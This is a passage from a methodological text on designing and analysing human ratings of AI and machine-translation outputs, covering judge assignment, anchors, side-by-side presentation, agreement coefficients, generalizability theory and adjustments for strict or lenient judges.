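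Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish advise collecting three to five ratings per output and making judges' assignments overlap. In the OpenAI summaries they reanalysed, many summaries had ratings from only one judge, but most judges had rated all 19 systems' summaries of each article they received, which gave enough overlap to estimate the judges' severity. They could not estimate a larger model that also included a term for each system, so they fitted a separate model to each system instead. Before hiring anyone, evaluators can simulate ratings from the planned assignment and fit the intended model to them to check that it can be estimated.

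Evaluators can also link judges with anchors, which are fixed outputs that every judge rates, whichever systems they otherwise see. If two judges give the same anchors average ratings of 4 and 5, the first is probably stricter. But a handful of anchors can't establish this for individual judges. With the components above and leaving taste aside, a comparison of two judges on four anchors has a standard error of 0.76 points, which is more than the typical judge's severity (0.71). Reducing the error to 0.30 would take 26 anchors. Anchors work much better for comparing whole panels. If this year's 12 judges and last year's 12 rate the same four anchors, the standard error for the difference between the panels' severity is 0.22. An evaluator can then tell whether a new system's higher score reflects better answers or a more lenient panel. The anchors should include good, middling and bad outputs,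 since a judge who keeps to the middle of the scale will seem harsh on good work and lenient on bad. Persuasion studies use a reference condition for a similar purpose.

Repeated items measure how consistent judges are with themselves. An evaluator shows a judge the same output twice, far enough apart that the judge is unlikely to remember the earlier rating. A repeat near the end of a session also helps to reveal drift. If the whole panel rates the same outputs half a point lower after an hour, the judges have become stricter.

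### Assignments that give the same ranking twice

Riley and colleagues tested how often a way of assigning judges would lead to the same conclusions if someone repeated the study. Professional translators had marked the errors in 181 documents translated by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, including human reference translations, with three people rating every version of each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings under various rules. For each rule they calculated the stable ranking probability, which is the share of pairs of simulated studies in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there.

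The best rule was to give one translator all the systems' versions of a document. For English–German, studies that did this were roughly twice as stable as studies that assigned translations without restriction. Giving each translator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a great deal, though generally less. The decomposition explains the difference. Equal numbers remove a translator's general severity from the comparison, and using the same documents also removes the translator's severity toward particular kinds of text, such as legal prose or sports reports.

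Rescaling each translator's scores afterwards partly corrected the unrestricted studies. It could close the gap with the best rule for English–Chinese but not for English–German.

With a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues found it better to have one person rate each document than to have two people rate half as many. Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion for summaries. Judd and colleagues show mathematically that this holds because giving each judge separate items brings more items into the study without reducing the number of judges. Suppose 20 judges each rate two chatbots' answers to 25 prompts. The standard error of the difference between the chatbots is 0.15 if the judges share a pool of 50 prompts, so that ten people rate each answer, and 0.12 if every judge has their own 25 prompts.

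The number of judges needed per output depends on the study's aim. An evaluator who only wants to rank systems gains by spreading the judges over more items. The advice to collect three to five ratings per output applies to scoring individual outputs or measuring how much the judges disagree, since both require several people to rate the same output. A study can serve both aims by assigning most items to one judge each and a smaller set to several.

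The evidence on how to divide the work among judges is mixed. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but for English–Chinese it worked better to have one translator in each group do nearly everything. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the English–Chinese translators' unusually close agreement on the overall ranking, though they often disagreed about single documents. They still recommend equal workloads, which is sensible because an evaluator can't know in advance that any one judge would give the same ranking as the others.

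All these simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators, so they probably understate how much a ranking would change with entirely new translators. Other researchers examine more directly how changing the judges affects rankings. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines stability by how well rankings based on different subsets of the judges agree. Parry et al. (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, combined several people's judgements of search results in 10,000 ways to see how often two search systems changed places. A stable ranking can still be wrong, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if every judge in the pool overrates long answers, the rankings will consistently favour wordy systems.

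### Showing outputs side by side

In the studies above, judges saw one output at a time. In a side-by-side design, they see two or more outputs for the same item together. The same terms cancel as in a crossed design, and part of the residual can also cancel, because the judge is in the same mood and reads the prompt the same way when rating each output. A judge may also notice that one translation omits a clause only after seeing that clause in the other.

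Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured these gains with professional translators. The same three people assessed translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and only choosing the better of two. When two Chinese–English systems made the same mistake, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the outputs separately and 68% if they saw them together. Agreement between translators rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but only from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English. Only choosing the better version cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but barely improved agreement.

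Showing judges more outputs at once helps only up to a point. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators assess ten English–Japanese translations, one of them human, viewing between one and four at a time. The researchers also included two duplicates to check whether the translators agreed with themselves.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Gap between two judges (points out of 100) | Gap between one judge's two ratings |
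|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend three, which was fastest, cutting the time by 31%. Judges also agreed with each other most when they saw three. They were about as consistent with themselves as judges who saw one, while those who saw two were clearly less consistent.

Side-by-side presentation also introduces contrast effects. An average answer looks worse next to an excellent one, so a system that repeatedly appears beside the strongest competitor is at a disadvantage. Zouhar and colleagues found a consistent but very small contrast effect. Varying which systems appear together spreads this effect evenly across them. Presentation had a much larger effect on absolute scores. Each of the ten translations averaged between 5 and 11 points higher when two were shown together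 than when one was shown alone. A company that set its pass mark using one format should not apply it to scores from another.

### Balancing the order and hiding the source

Zouhar and colleagues found little difference between scores for the first and last positions on the screen. Evaluators should still vary the order, since a long chatbot answer may tire a reader more than a paragraph of translation does. With four systems, four orders are enough for each system to appear in every position once and directly follow every other system once: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. If judges use these orders equally often, any general advantage of coming first cancels out. Balancing can't remove an effect that differs by direction, such as when seeing A's strong answers lowers judges' scores for B but seeing B's weak answers doesn't change their scores for A. Evaluators can check for this by comparing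 B's scores after A with its scores after the other systems.

Judges should not know which system wrote an output, because a name that suggests a stronger or weaker model can shift their ratings, as it did in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. Having the same people judge every system doesn't remove this effect, because the name changes with the system. Adding more judges doesn't reduce it either if most of them share the same expectations about the models.

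The same problem arises when judges compare human writing with AI writing. Suppose that readers rate an AI's condolence letters 0.2 points higher than human ones, but take 0.5 points off anything labelled "AI". The AI's letters would lead by 0.2 points without labels, but trail by 0.3 with honest ones. To measure both effects, an evaluator can randomly label letters of each kind as human or AI and tell participants the truth afterwards. The effect of the label is the difference between labels, averaged over both kinds of letter, and the effect of the writing is the difference between kinds, averaged over both labels. Honest labels are appropriate if the evaluator wants to know how people will respond to a product they know is an AI.

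Removing a system's name may not hide which system wrote an output. A chatbot may mention its developer, use a characteristic layout or reply unusually fast. Evaluators can delete self-references, display every output in the same typeface and equalise delays. They should be more careful about rewriting a system's style, since users of the real product will encounter it too. Evaluators can check how well the concealment worked by asking judges at the end to guess which system wrote each output.

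### A plan for four systems, 12 judges and 60 items

In a plan that combines these ideas, each judge rates all four systems on 15 items, one output at a time, and finishes one item before starting the next. Each judge gives 60 ratings, and the 12 judges give 720 altogether. Three judges rate every output, and each judge shares ten items with each neighbour in the list of judges, so the whole panel is linked in a ring.

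| Judge | Items, in this order | Order of systems for the first item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–15 | ABDC |
| 2 | 6–20 | CDBA |
| 3 | 11–25 | ABDC |
| 4 | 16–30 | DACB |
| 5 | 21–35 | BCAD |
| 6 | 26–40 | DACB |
| 7 | 31–45 | CDBA |
| 8 | 36–50 | ABDC |
| 9 | 41–55 | CDBA |
| 10 | 46–60 | BCAD |
| 11 | 51–60, then 1–5 | DACB |
| 12 | 56–60, then 1–10 | BCAD |

After the first item, each judge moves through the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB in turn, and returns to ABDC after DACB. Each order occurs 45 times across the panel, and the three judges of any item see its outputs in three different orders. Every item also comes early in one judge's session, in the middle of another's and late in a third's. The evaluator should shuffle the items before numbering them, assign people to the 12 rows at random and hide the systems' names. Everyone rates four anchor outputs at the start and again at the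 end, which brings the total to 68 ratings per judge, or about an hour and a half at the translators' pace.

With the components above and the anchors excluded, the standard error for the difference between any two systems is 0.19. If the same 12 people instead formed four panels of three, and each panel rated all 60 outputs of one system, they would still produce 720 ratings, but the standard error would be 0.65. Having all 12 judges rate all 240 outputs would require four times as many ratings and reduce the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.16.

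## Measuring how much of the variation comes from the judges

The standard errors in that plan came from invented variance components. In practice, evaluators have to estimate these components from ratings. Many published evaluations instead report an agreement coefficient, a single number for how closely the judges' ratings match. These coefficients help identify careless judges and vague instructions, but they are a poor guide to whether a comparison between systems would hold with different judges.

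### What the agreement coefficients compute

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two judges give the same answer. It can be high even when the judges hardly look at the outputs, provided that one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose two judges each accept 90 of the same 100 chatbot answers and reject ten:

| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 82 | 8 |
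| First judge rejects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers. But if each had picked ten answers to reject at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average, because both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges get beyond this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

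A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 0.11 here is a reason for concern, since the judges agreed on only two of the ten answers that each rejected. But kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the judges. If the two had each accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.68. Judges can therefore look less reliable when they rate a better chatbot, because there is little to reject.

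If one judge gives every item the same answer and the other does not, kappa is always zero. This happened in the evaluation of *ragR* (2026), a software package for assessing AI answers drawn from retrieved documents. Two annotators disagreed about only one of 30 statements, but one of them had marked all 30 as supported. The evaluation also reports Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement keeps the coefficient high when nearly every answer falls in one category. For the two judges in the table, AC1 is 0.80. The 0.11 and the 0.80 come from the same data and differ only because the two coefficients assume different things about how judges would guess, so an evaluator should publish the four counts along with either coefficient.

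Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. It takes the share of pairs of judges who agree about each output and averages it over the outputs. It estimates chance agreement from how often the whole panel used each rating. The result doesn't depend on which judge gave which rating, so it can't show that one judge is stricter than the rest. In their basic forms, both kappas also count a 6 and a 7 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 7. Weighted versions count close ratings as partial agreement.

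Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and with missing ratings. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, for example by treating any two different categories as equally far apart, or by squaring the difference between two scores. Kishore points out that alpha does not separate the sources of error, so a low value could come from the judges' severity, taste or carelessness.

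The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the outputs. *How Far Are We?* (2026), a study of mathematical-modelling reports, uses the version for judges drawn from a larger population:

ICC(2,1) = output variance / (output variance + judge variance + residual variance)

ICC(3,1), the version for a fixed panel, leaves the judge variance out. The difference matters when one judge is always exactly one point harsher than another. Suppose the first gives five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the second gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6:

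| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC(3,1) | 1.00 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.83 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.80 |

If both judges rate every system, the one-point gap cancels and the perfect correlation is the relevant figure. If each judge rates a different system, the gap adds a full point of error to the comparison, which the correlation doesn't reflect. Sadab and Sakhawat at first made this mistake with their emoji benchmark, taking correlations of about 0.17 between their judges as a sign of low but positive agreement. When they switched to alpha, which counts differences in severity, they got 0.014. One pair of judges had a correlation of 0.17 and an alpha of −0.11.

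### Why agreement does not settle the question

Suppose 60% of people find chatbot A more persuasive than its rivals and 40% do not. Two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time. If both options are chosen equally often overall, kappa and alpha are about 0.04. Yet with 882 independent votes on A, its 60% is six standard errors above an even split. When individuals agree weakly, each vote carries little information, but a large study can make up for that by collecting votes from many people.

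In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared 22 debaters, 13 students and nine versions of language models, who had argued about British government policy. Crowdworkers read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker or called a tie. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 votes in total and 882 on each debater. Agreement between judges was low (alpha was 0.188), but all nine language models ranked above all 13 students. Separate rankings by the judges' age, sex and politics were similar to the overall ranking. The ranking from left-leaning judges reversed the overall order for 3% of the pairs of debaters, and the ranking from right-leaning judges did so for 11%.

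Part of this similarity is built in, because each group's votes also count towards the overall ranking. Women, who reversed under 3% of the pairs, cast 57% of all the votes. The right-leaning group is a better test, since it cast only 14%. The 58 judges over 70 cast fewer than 2% and still put 78% of the pairs in the same order. Robinson and colleagues do not report how much of the remaining difference chance could explain. Readers' overall preference for the models' debating over the students' looks secure, but the order among those ranked close together does not. Each judge voted only three times, which limited the effect of any one person's taste. The ranking would have been far less trustworthy if three judges with the same low agreement had each cast 3,234 votes.

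High agreement can also mislead, since judges may share a bias. Kishore built one into the simulated grading study, in which language models graded learners' requests. The models' scores rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of extra length, beyond any preference for length among the human graders. The models' scores still agreed well with each other and with the humans' scores, and reliability looked excellent. The bias even raised the apparent reliability, because the score differences it caused counted as true variance between the requests. It showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between the models' and the humans' scores with the length of each request.

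Comparing ratings with an outside standard can expose a bias that the judges share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much the teachers' pupils learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers. Combining their ratings, even by keeping only unanimous verdicts, made the match with pupils' learning worse. These judges were models, but Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, warn that humans and models may also agree only because they have similar biases. Few evaluations of helpfulness can check their judges against a measure as solid as pupils' progress.

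How much agreement to expect depends on the task. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well individual human judges matched the combined verdict of all the judges in several datasets. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for the safety of chatbot conversations to 1.0 for identifying the strategy behind a piece of reasoning. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) found that agreement on machine-written text is usually below the levels researchers call acceptable, but cautioned against maximizing agreement because language is so varied. If readers really differ about which joke is funnier, a panel trained to agree will no longer represent them.

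### Estimating the components

Generalizability theory replaces the single coefficient with an estimate for each source of variation. An analyst calculates these estimates, called variance components, in the first stage, the generalizability study. The table shows invented average ratings from four judges who each rated three chatbots on the same prompts.

| | A | B | C | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
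| Judge 1 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Judge 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Judge 3 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Judge 4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| System's average | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

A's average is 0.3 above the overall average, so Judge 1, whose average is 5.9, would be expected to give it 6.2. The actual rating is 6.3, which leaves 0.1 unexplained. The squares of all 12 leftovers add up to 0.18, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a leftover variance of 0.03.

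The three chatbots' average scores have a variance of 0.09. Even if the chatbots were equally good, the leftovers would give these averages a variance of 0.03/4 = 0.0075, since each is taken over four judges. Subtracting this gives a system component of about 0.08. The judges' averages, each taken over three chatbots, have a variance of 0.467, and subtracting 0.03/3 = 0.01 gives a judge component of about 0.46. In these data, the variance in the judges' severity is more than five times the variance in the chatbots' quality.

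The leftover 0.03 mixes the judges' tastes with noise from the limited number of prompts, and the system component also contains some luck in the choice of prompts. Separating them requires the individual ratings. In R, an analyst would fit

rating ~ 1 + (1 | system) + (1 | judge) + (1 | item) + (1 | judge:system) + (1 | system:item) + (1 | judge:item)

Each bracket stands for one component, and the residual is the variation left over. Such a model also works when some ratings are missing. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

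Leaving the judges out of the model can produce false findings. *Who and What?* (2026) reran a published analysis of how annotators' characteristics affect their ratings. The original analysis had allowed for differences between items but not between individual annotators. When the model included a term for each annotator, every significant effect disappeared.

### Systems, not texts, as the thing measured

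The analyst also has to decide which differences count as real, which here are the differences between systems. Anand (2026) observes in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that earlier applications of generalizability theory to language-model evaluation mostly measured differences between single texts. They therefore assessed the quality of the annotation, not how well the benchmark could distinguish systems. The finding that 27% of the variance in experts' ratings of mental-health conversations reflected the responses also describes differences between texts.

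A study can show strong agreement among judges about the texts without distinguishing the chatbots that wrote them. For example, every judge might rate the answers to a tax question lower than the answers to a cooking question, whichever chatbot wrote them.

Scores can look much more reliable when the analysis ignores how performance varies from task to task. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two trained raters scored stories and emails written by 30 learners of Chinese. The reliability of one rater's story scores was 0.75 if the story task was treated as the only one of interest, and 0.57 if it was treated as one of many that the learners might have received. For emails, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.54. The ratings were the same in both analyses. An ordinary inter-rater correlation corresponds to the higher figures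 because it compares two readings of one text and leaves out how the writer would do on another task. A chatbot's score has the same weakness if it rests on a few prompts.

### Coefficients for rankings and for absolute scores

In the second stage, the decision study, the analyst uses the components to project how reliable other designs would be. The components from the previous section were 0.50 for judges, 0.10 for judge-by-system, 0.20 for system-by-item, 0.15 for judge-by-item and 1.00 for the residual. Two more are needed here, and 0.06 for systems and 0.30 for items will serve. If nj judges all rate every system on the same ni items, the error variances in a system's average are

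ranking error = judge-by-system/nj + system-by-item/ni + residual/(nj × ni)

absolute error = ranking error + judge/nj + item/ni + judge-by-item/(nj × ni)

The generalizability coefficient, used for rankings, is the system component divided by the sum of the system component and the ranking error. The dependability coefficient, used for absolute scores, replaces the ranking error with the absolute error. With ten judges and 50 items, the ranking error is 0.010 + 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.016, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.06/0.076 = 0.79. This is roughly the correlation to expect between the systems' scores in this study and in a repeat with new judges and new items. The absolute error is 0.072, so the dependability coefficient is 0.06/0.132 = 0.45. The same ratings can therefore give a fairly good ranking of the systems but be a poor basis for deciding which ones pass a threshold.

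With a single judge, the coefficient for rankings could not exceed 0.06/(0.06 + 0.10) = 0.38, however many items were rated. Anand measured this kind of ceiling for panels of language models that scored other models' answers. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the ceiling for one judge was 0.60 with a panel of nine models and 0.80 after Anand removed an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. The ceiling therefore depended on which models were in the panel, and it would likewise depend on the mix of people in a pool with both trained and careless judges. Replacing a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own, which also supplied reference answers for some questions, cut the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3. These figures come from machine judges, but they suggest that an evaluator should try a better scoring guide before tripling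 the panel.

The coefficients also depend on which systems take part. If the ten judges compared more closely matched systems, with a system variance component of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the coefficient for rankings would drop from 0.79 to 0.38, even though the judges were just as consistent. The standard error of the difference between two systems would still be 0.18. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference that would be statistically significant, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 0.35 points here. A study would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.50 points for 80% of studies to detect it.

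### Dividing 500 ratings between judges and items

An evaluator who can collect 500 ratings per system might ask ten judges to rate 50 items each, or 50 judges to rate ten each. The variance components show how much precision each choice would gain.

| Judges × items | Standard error of a difference | Coefficient for ranking | Standard error of one system's score | Coefficient for absolute scores |
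|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 50 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 50 × 10 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 16 × 31 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 25 × 20 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

For rankings, 50 judges rating ten items do worse than ten judges rating 50, because with only ten items the result depends heavily on which ones the evaluator chose. The best split makes the ratio of judges to items equal to the ratio of the judge-by-system component to the system-by-item component. Here that is 0.10 to 0.20, which gives about 16 judges and 31 items, though 19 judges and 27 items would do practically as well. For absolute scores, the judges' severity and the items' difficulty also matter. The ratio becomes 0.60 to 0.50, and the best split is about 25 judges and 20 items. This split is also a good compromise if the evaluator wants both a ranking and a pass mark, because it ranks the systems as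 well as ten judges and 50 items do.

In the 50 × 10 design, averaging over 50 judges would give the scores of individual texts a reliability of 0.96, but the ranking of the systems has a reliability of only 0.71.

Anand found a similar balance with machine judges on MT-Bench. The best numbers of judges and items both grew with the budget, from four judges and 30 items at 120 ratings per system to ten judges and 108 items at 1,080. Human judges also cost money to recruit and train, which favours somewhat fewer judges with longer sessions.

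This trade-off arises because every judge rates the same items. Giving each judge separate prompts, in line with the findings of Riley and colleagues, would lower the standard error from 0.22 to 0.09 for 50 judges with 10 prompts each, and from 0.18 to 0.16 for 10 judges with 50 prompts each.

Other researchers seem to favour more ratings per item instead. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed budget could give more reproducible results with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. When Pandita and colleagues kept track of individual judges, the best number was between 40 and 100 ratings per conversation in one dataset, though a single rating per comment was enough to compare accuracy in another. These studies simulate a different task, in which two models try to reproduce people's answers. The models are compared with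 the spread of human answers to each item, which one person's answer estimates poorly. When people rate the systems' own outputs, an evaluator needs a good average for each system, even if the average for each output is poor.

### What studies of human ratings have found

Few studies have split the variance in human ratings of AI outputs by source while treating the system as the thing being measured. The clearest example is Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji benchmark. Apart from the systems themselves, differences in judges' severity accounted for 29.1% of the variance, their differing views of particular sentences for 22.9%, the sentences for 7.3% and the residual for 32.6%. Each pair of judges ranked the systems in unrelated or partly reversed orders, with rank correlations of −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07.

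They calculated a coefficient of 0.34 for the ranking, and projected that it would take 27 judges to reach 0.8 and 70 to reach 0.9. These figures are probably optimistic. The systems' averages differed by less than the judges' conflicting tastes alone would produce, so the subtraction used for the four judges above would give a negative system component, which analysts conventionally set to zero. The projection seems to treat the raw spread of the averages as real differences between the systems. With an estimate of zero, the data can't show that any number of judges would be enough.

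The results for experts are more encouraging in SummEval, a dataset of machine-written news summaries in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Anand reanalysed one of the rated qualities and found that judge-by-system variance was 0.34 times the system variance for the experts and 0.67 times for the crowdworkers. A single expert could therefore reach a coefficient of at most 0.75, and a single crowdworker 0.60. The crowdworkers' scores also hardly differed between systems, so they would need many more ratings to come near their ceiling. The same reanalysis shows that reliable scores can still differ from the experts' verdict. When Anand increased a panel of machine judges from one to nine and the articles from ten to 50, the coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' verdict rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

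Other datasets have too few ratings per output to show much about individual judges. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations on which physicians assess AI replies, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Cases had between two and five graders, with a median of two. Such a disagreement rate depends on the number of graders per case. If 10% of physicians would dissent on any given reply, two graders would disagree in 18% of cases and five graders in 41%.

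When several people have rated each output but nobody recorded who they were, an analyst can still split the variance in two. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculates the variance among repeated ratings of the same output and subtracts it from the total variance. The remainder comes from real differences in quality between outputs, which even a perfect annotator would find. From these two figures, an analyst can calculate how many ratings would match the precision of a perfect annotator. However, the method treats severity, taste and slips all as noise and assumes that more ratings will average them out. That assumption fails if the extra ratings come from the same few people, as the example of chatbots A and B showed.

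### Asking the same judge twice

Having judges score some items twice shows how much of the disagreement between judges comes from slips and how much from lasting differences in their standards. When Zouhar and colleagues showed translations one at a time, two judges' scores differed by 20.0 points out of 100 on average, and a single judge's two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7. Variance scales with the square of these differences, so the judges' own inconsistency explains about a quarter of the disagreement, or (9.7/20.0)². The rest reflects more lasting differences in severity, taste or interpretation, which a judge would carry into the next study.

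How consistently annotators repeat their own ratings can vary greatly between questions in the same task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators assessed spoken descriptions of video for blind viewers, including both human-made and AI-generated descriptions, and rated part of the material twice. Kappa between an annotator's two ratings of overall quality was 0.72 for Italian and 0.80 for German. For whether a description left a gap in the context, kappa was 0.04, barely better than chance. An evaluator should rewrite or drop a question like that before collecting more answers.

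The Italian annotator never gave the top rating of five stars, even to descriptions written by people. A judge can therefore be both severe and consistent, so a high repeat score doesn't show that a judge's standards are typical. Judges can also be inconsistent, especially in detailed tasks. When annotators in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) marked errors in the same translations twice, two months apart, the same annotator marked at least part of the same passage in only 30% of cases.

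Repeat ratings help reveal careless judges and unclear questions, but they add little precision because they average out only the slips. Suppose that slips account for 0.60 of the residual of 1.00 and that ten judges each have time for 100 ratings per system. The standard error of a difference between systems is 0.18 if they rate 50 items twice and 0.16 if they rate 100 items once. Repeating about a tenth of the items is usually enough for diagnosis.

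### How little a few judges reveal about judges in general

Most evaluations use so few judges that any estimate of how much judges vary is very uncertain. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for an estimated judge component of 0.50. The intervals hold if severity follows a normal distribution in the population of judges and each judge has rated so many items that their average is almost exact.

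| Judges | Plausible range for the true component |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 to 20 |
| 5 | 0.18 to 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.24 to 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.67 |

A variance component of 20 is impossible on a 7-point scale, so ratings from three judges put practically no upper limit on how much judges vary. The three may all happen to be moderate, even if the pool they came from includes extremes. Kishore found much the same with three simulated graders, estimating a severity component of 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. That estimate already used 7,200 ratings, so adding more ratings from the same judges doesn't help.

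Taste is easier to estimate than severity when there are many systems, because each judge then shows a separate preference about each one. If three judges rate eight systems, an estimate of 0.10 for the judge-by-system component has an interval from about 0.05 to 0.25. This assumes that how much a judge likes one system is unrelated to how much the same judge likes another. That assumption often fails, as it did with the judge who favoured every system that produced a lot of emojis, and the interval is then too narrow.

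An evaluator who plans a study from a small pilot should therefore try the whole range of plausible values for the taste component, not only the best estimate. If the component is 0.05, ten judges and 50 items would give a standard error of 0.15 for the difference between two systems. If the component is 0.25, the standard error would rise to 0.25, and the evaluator would need about 38 judges to bring it back to 0.15 with the same 50 items.

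## Adjusting rating-scale scores for strict and lenient judges

If every judge has rated every system, differences in strictness cancel out when the systems are compared, and the scores need little adjustment. But evaluators are often given ratings that a labelling company collected from whichever judges were free, so some systems were rated by stricter judges than others. A statistical adjustment can partly correct for this by estimating how strict each judge is and removing that effect from the scores. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about who rated what.

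### Subtracting each judge's average

The simplest method subtracts each judge's average rating from each of that judge's ratings. It assumes that all judges rated outputs of the same average quality, so a low average can only mean that the judge is strict. The earlier example of Ana and Ben, who rated overlapping pairs of systems, shows what happens when this assumption is false.

| | A | B | C |
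|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 5.8 | 5.3 | |
| Ben's ratings | | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Ana's, minus her average of 5.55 | +0.25 | −0.25 | |
| Ben's, minus his average of 4.00 | | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Subtracting each judge's average leaves A 0.35 points ahead of C, half the 0.7-point lead found by comparing both systems with B. The lead shrank because Ana's average was high partly because she rated better systems. If each judge had rated only one system, the subtraction would give every system an average of exactly zero.

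A regression avoids this mistake by estimating the systems and the judges at the same time:

rating = system + judge + error

For these four numbers, it gives A the same 0.7-point lead as the comparison through B. The judges' assignments must overlap, but one judge can have seen better systems than another.

### Standardising each judge's scores

Judges also differ in how widely they spread their ratings, and many evaluators correct for both habits at once by converting ratings to z-scores:

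z = (rating − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, has ranked its entrants this way. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) showed how much the result depends on the rest of a judge's batch. The table gives the z-score of a translation that scored 50 out of 100.

| All the ratings in the batch | z-score of a 50 |
|---|---|
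| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The three judges may have identical standards but different batches. The second batch could contain a translation that the organisers deliberately spoiled as an attention check, and the third could contain an excellent human translation. On one of the platforms used in the 2020 competition, the share of batches that included a human translation ranged from 8% to 73% across languages. A system whose output shared a batch with a human translation would tend to get lower z-scores. When Knowles simulated rankings from the real ratings, including one unusually good or bad system could change the order of the others.

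Dividing by the standard deviation causes two further problems. A judge who happened to see several systems of nearly equal quality has a small standard deviation, so the division magnifies trivial differences between those systems. The division also gives a judge who clicks at random over the whole scale the same spread as an attentive one, so it doesn't correct for a judge's failure to tell good systems from bad ones.

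Judges do have the scoring habits that this adjustment tries to correct. At WMT in 2022, several judges scored the same set of translations before starting on their own batches. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that the judges used the 0–100 scale very differently even on this identical material. An evaluator with such a calibration set can compute each judge's average and standard deviation from the shared outputs alone, which answers the objection about unequal batches. As with anchors, the set needs more than a handful of outputs. It should also use the same screen layout as the main task, because Knowles and Lo found that small features of the interface affected which scores people chose.

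### Mixed models and judges with few ratings

A judge who has given only two ratings may look harsh because of one bad output. The regression takes such a judge's average at face value. A mixed model, which treats judges as a sample from a population, pulls it towards the average of all judges:

estimated severity = observed deviation × severity variance / (severity variance + error variance / number of ratings)

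Suppose the severity variance is 0.50, the error variance of a single rating is 1.00, and two judges both score an average of 1.2 points below what is expected for the systems they rated. The first judge has given two ratings, so the fraction of this gap attributed to severity is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5 and the estimated severity is 0.6. The second has given 50 ratings, so the fraction is 0.96 and the estimate is 1.15. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, or partial pooling. It makes the estimates more accurate on average and is useful for crowdsourced ratings, where many people do a few tasks and leave.

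Shrinkage assumes that a judge's severity is unrelated to which systems they rate. If system A's developers recruit lenient friends who give only two ratings each, the model will underestimate the friends' leniency, and part of it will remain in A's score. Randomly assigning judges to systems protects against this.

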